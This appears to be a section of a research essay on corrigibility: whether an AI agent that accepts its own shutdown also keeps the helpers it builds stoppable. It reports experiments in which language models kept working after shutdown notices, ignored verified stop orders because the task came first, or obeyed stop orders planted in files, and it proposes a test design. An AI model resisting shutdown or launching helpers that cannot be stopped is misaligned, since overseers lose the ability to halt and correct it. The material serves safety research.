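In a 2024 forum post, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Rubi Hudson argues that corrigibility doesn't require an agent to ensure that its helpers are corrigible. Thornley cites the post to explain his own narrow focus. Hudson keeps only one of the five conditions from 2015, that an agent should not try to prevent its own shutdown. He calls this condition "anti-natural", meaning that designers can't straightforwardly express it by ranking end states. He thinks designers can deal with the other conditions separately. In his view, obeying a shutdown order follows once a channel for it exists. He treats the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown as a matter of usefulness, and thinks it goes too far because people sometimes want an agent to get itself switched off.

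Hudson agrees that it would be disastrous for a corrigible agent to create an incorrigible one. But he writes that it would be comparably bad for the agent to start a nuclear war or steer a huge asteroid into the Earth, and that nobody would call those failures of corrigibility. He classes all of them as failures of safe exploration, which means learning and acting without causing irreversible damage. He proposes changing the agent's ordinary goal so that it favours outcomes that have little impact and that people can reverse. He conceded that nobody had such a goal ready to use, and he knew of almost no one working on it.

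In the construction case, Hudson's approach would put the stop routine into U_N. If U_N scores unstoppable cranes ten units lower, their v_N falls from 100 to 90, and even the 2015 agent writes the routine, because doing so scores 99. The agent still gives no weight to v_S and maximizes U_N, so it meets the fifth condition on the strictest reading. The best defence of indifference as a partial solution is that the correction term handles the agent's own button and the ordinary goal handles everything else.

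This division puts the protection against runaway helpers in the function that the programmers don't trust. If they later find that the part about helpers was wrong, they can correct the agent but not the unstoppable helpers it has already launched.

Hudson's later work also makes the division look less clear. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, he has to let the agent refuse updates on its helpers' behalf, because otherwise the agent would have the same reason to protect a useful helper from its overseers as to protect itself. So the resistance that Hudson considers anti-natural can arise over a helper's off switch as well as the agent's own.

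Hudson also treats manipulation as a safe exploration problem. A commenter on the 2024 post asked how anyone could tell, from the physical universe in a hundred years, whether an AI had manipulated the commenter in 2032. Hudson replied that the right tools for low-impact AI don't exist yet, but that if they did, he would use them to avoid manipulation in the short term while people worked toward a fully aligned system. A ranking of end states has similar trouble with stoppability. If an agent deletes its crane software when the building is finished, the site looks the same whether or not the software would have obeyed a stop order. The ranking would have to cover what happens along the way, and what would have happened if someone had given that order.

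Thorstad narrows the problem differently, to agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He asks whether it is hard to design such an agent to shut down on request, and he can answer that without considering whether the agent preserves safety measures. But the debate he is assessing begins with the reassurance that people could simply switch off a malfunctioning system. If the agent's helpers are causing the catastrophe, switching off the agent won't end it, so the reassurance holds only if the agent also preserves safety measures.

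Researchers lose nothing by studying an agent's own shutdown button separately, and the results on causal indifference show that doing so can be fruitful. But a design that makes an agent indifferent to its own shutdown is only part of the solution to building a system that people can stop. The rest has to come from the agent's goal or from controls outside the agent.

### What experiments have measured

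Most of the available experiments test how a model responds to its own shutdown. Thorstad considers the study by Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive of the earlier ones. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

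The models had instructions to finish the problems, so some of this behaviour may reflect confusion about which instruction took priority. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next task, the resistance disappeared. *ShutdownMod* found much lower rates of resistance in newer models that had a clear way to stop.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can halt AI agents, highlights another result from Schlatter and colleagues. Models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A parent agent may therefore achieve little by adding a sentence to a helper's system prompt about obeying stop orders.

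*The Law of Stop* also points out that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out. Whether people can halt the system depends on what the model produces, what the program is allowed to do and who controls those permissions. Researchers control the permissions for a model under test, but a parent agent may have written its helper's program and set the permissions itself. An experiment on a model's own shutdown therefore leaves out the parent's choices, which matter most for whether people can halt the helper.

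Biyani and colleagues provide evidence about one of these choices, whether the recipient can check who sent a stop order. Besides the signed orders in their main tests, they sent the same orders as plain text, with no way to check the sender:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
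| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

The rates come from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The planted requests were stop orders that the researchers hid in files and query results, where a model should ignore them. Gemini usually obeyed plain-text orders but also stopped for most of the planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted order but also failed to stop for nearly half of the genuine ones.

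A parent that wants its helper to obey only its overseers has to give the helper a way to check signatures. This is part of the work of making the helper stoppable. Researchers also shouldn't score a helper by obedience alone, since a helper that any stranger can switch off could get the highest score.

Checking the signature on a stop order doesn't ensure that a model will obey it. In the recorded sessions with developers, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. When models gave a reason, they often said that the task came first. Some treated a token-budget warning as a reason to work faster, although it told them to stop. A helper that has nearly finished its job might respond to a stop order in the same way.

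Researchers have begun to study how models treat the shutdown of other models. Biyani and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Potter and colleagues on "peer-preservation" in frontier models. Protecting an existing model differs from building a new helper without a stop routine. A model might protect a peer because the prompt presents it as a colleague, but omit a stop routine only to save time. An experiment on helpers therefore has to have the model build one and give it a reason to leave out the stop routine.

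### A direct test

The test should measure how much an agent will give up to choose the stoppable option, so it has to vary how much that choice requires it to give up. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) contains prompts that could serve as a starting point. A language model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, which the prompt rates from 0 to 10. Another version replaces shutdown with a period of human oversight. By changing the rating, researchers can find the level at which a model stops picking 3.

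For helpers, the model could receive an ordinary programming job that needs a long-running background process, along with two libraries for building it. One library supports a signed stop order and the other ignores it. In some runs they perform equally well, and in others the stoppable one is slower by 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Researchers would record how often the model chooses the stoppable library at each cost. With 200 runs per cost, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points. The theory predicts distinct patterns:

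| Attitude to stoppable helpers | Expected choices as the stoppable library gets slower |
|---|---|
| Indifference | Habit or chance decides at equal speed; the unstoppable library wins at any added cost |
| Preferential gap | A mixture of both libraries over a range of costs |
| Bounded preference | The stoppable library up to some cost, then the other one |
| Absolute priority | The stoppable library at every cost |

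In some runs, the test should also make the library for building unstoppable helpers the slower one. A model that still chose it would be giving up speed to avoid building helpers that can be shut down, which would be the most worrying result.

To help find out why a model gives something up to build a helper that can be shut down, researchers could vary the harm a runaway helper would do and the chance that anyone would need to stop it. An agent with the 2015 correction term would ignore both. A causally indifferent agent would respond to the harm but not to the chance of a stop order, and an agent that weighs each case by its actual probability would respond to both.

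Several things could mislead the researchers. A model might choose the stoppable library because it looks better made, so a control test should offer a different attractive feature, such as clearer error messages, with the same range of drawbacks. The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* instruct the model to maximize points, which makes a preference hard to distinguish from obedience. Researchers should therefore run the programming job both with and without an instruction to maximize speed. The model might also recognize the test. In *ShutdownMod*, AI judges found transcripts based on recorded developer sessions much harder to identify as tests than those based on standard benchmarks, so recorded sessions would make a better setting.

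Choosing the right library also doesn't guarantee that the helper will stop. Biyani and colleagues note that a model can agree to terminate without any process having ended for good. The researchers would therefore have to send each helper a real stop order. They could then let the helper build its own helper and repeat the measurement, to replace the assumed 99% per generation with an observed figure.
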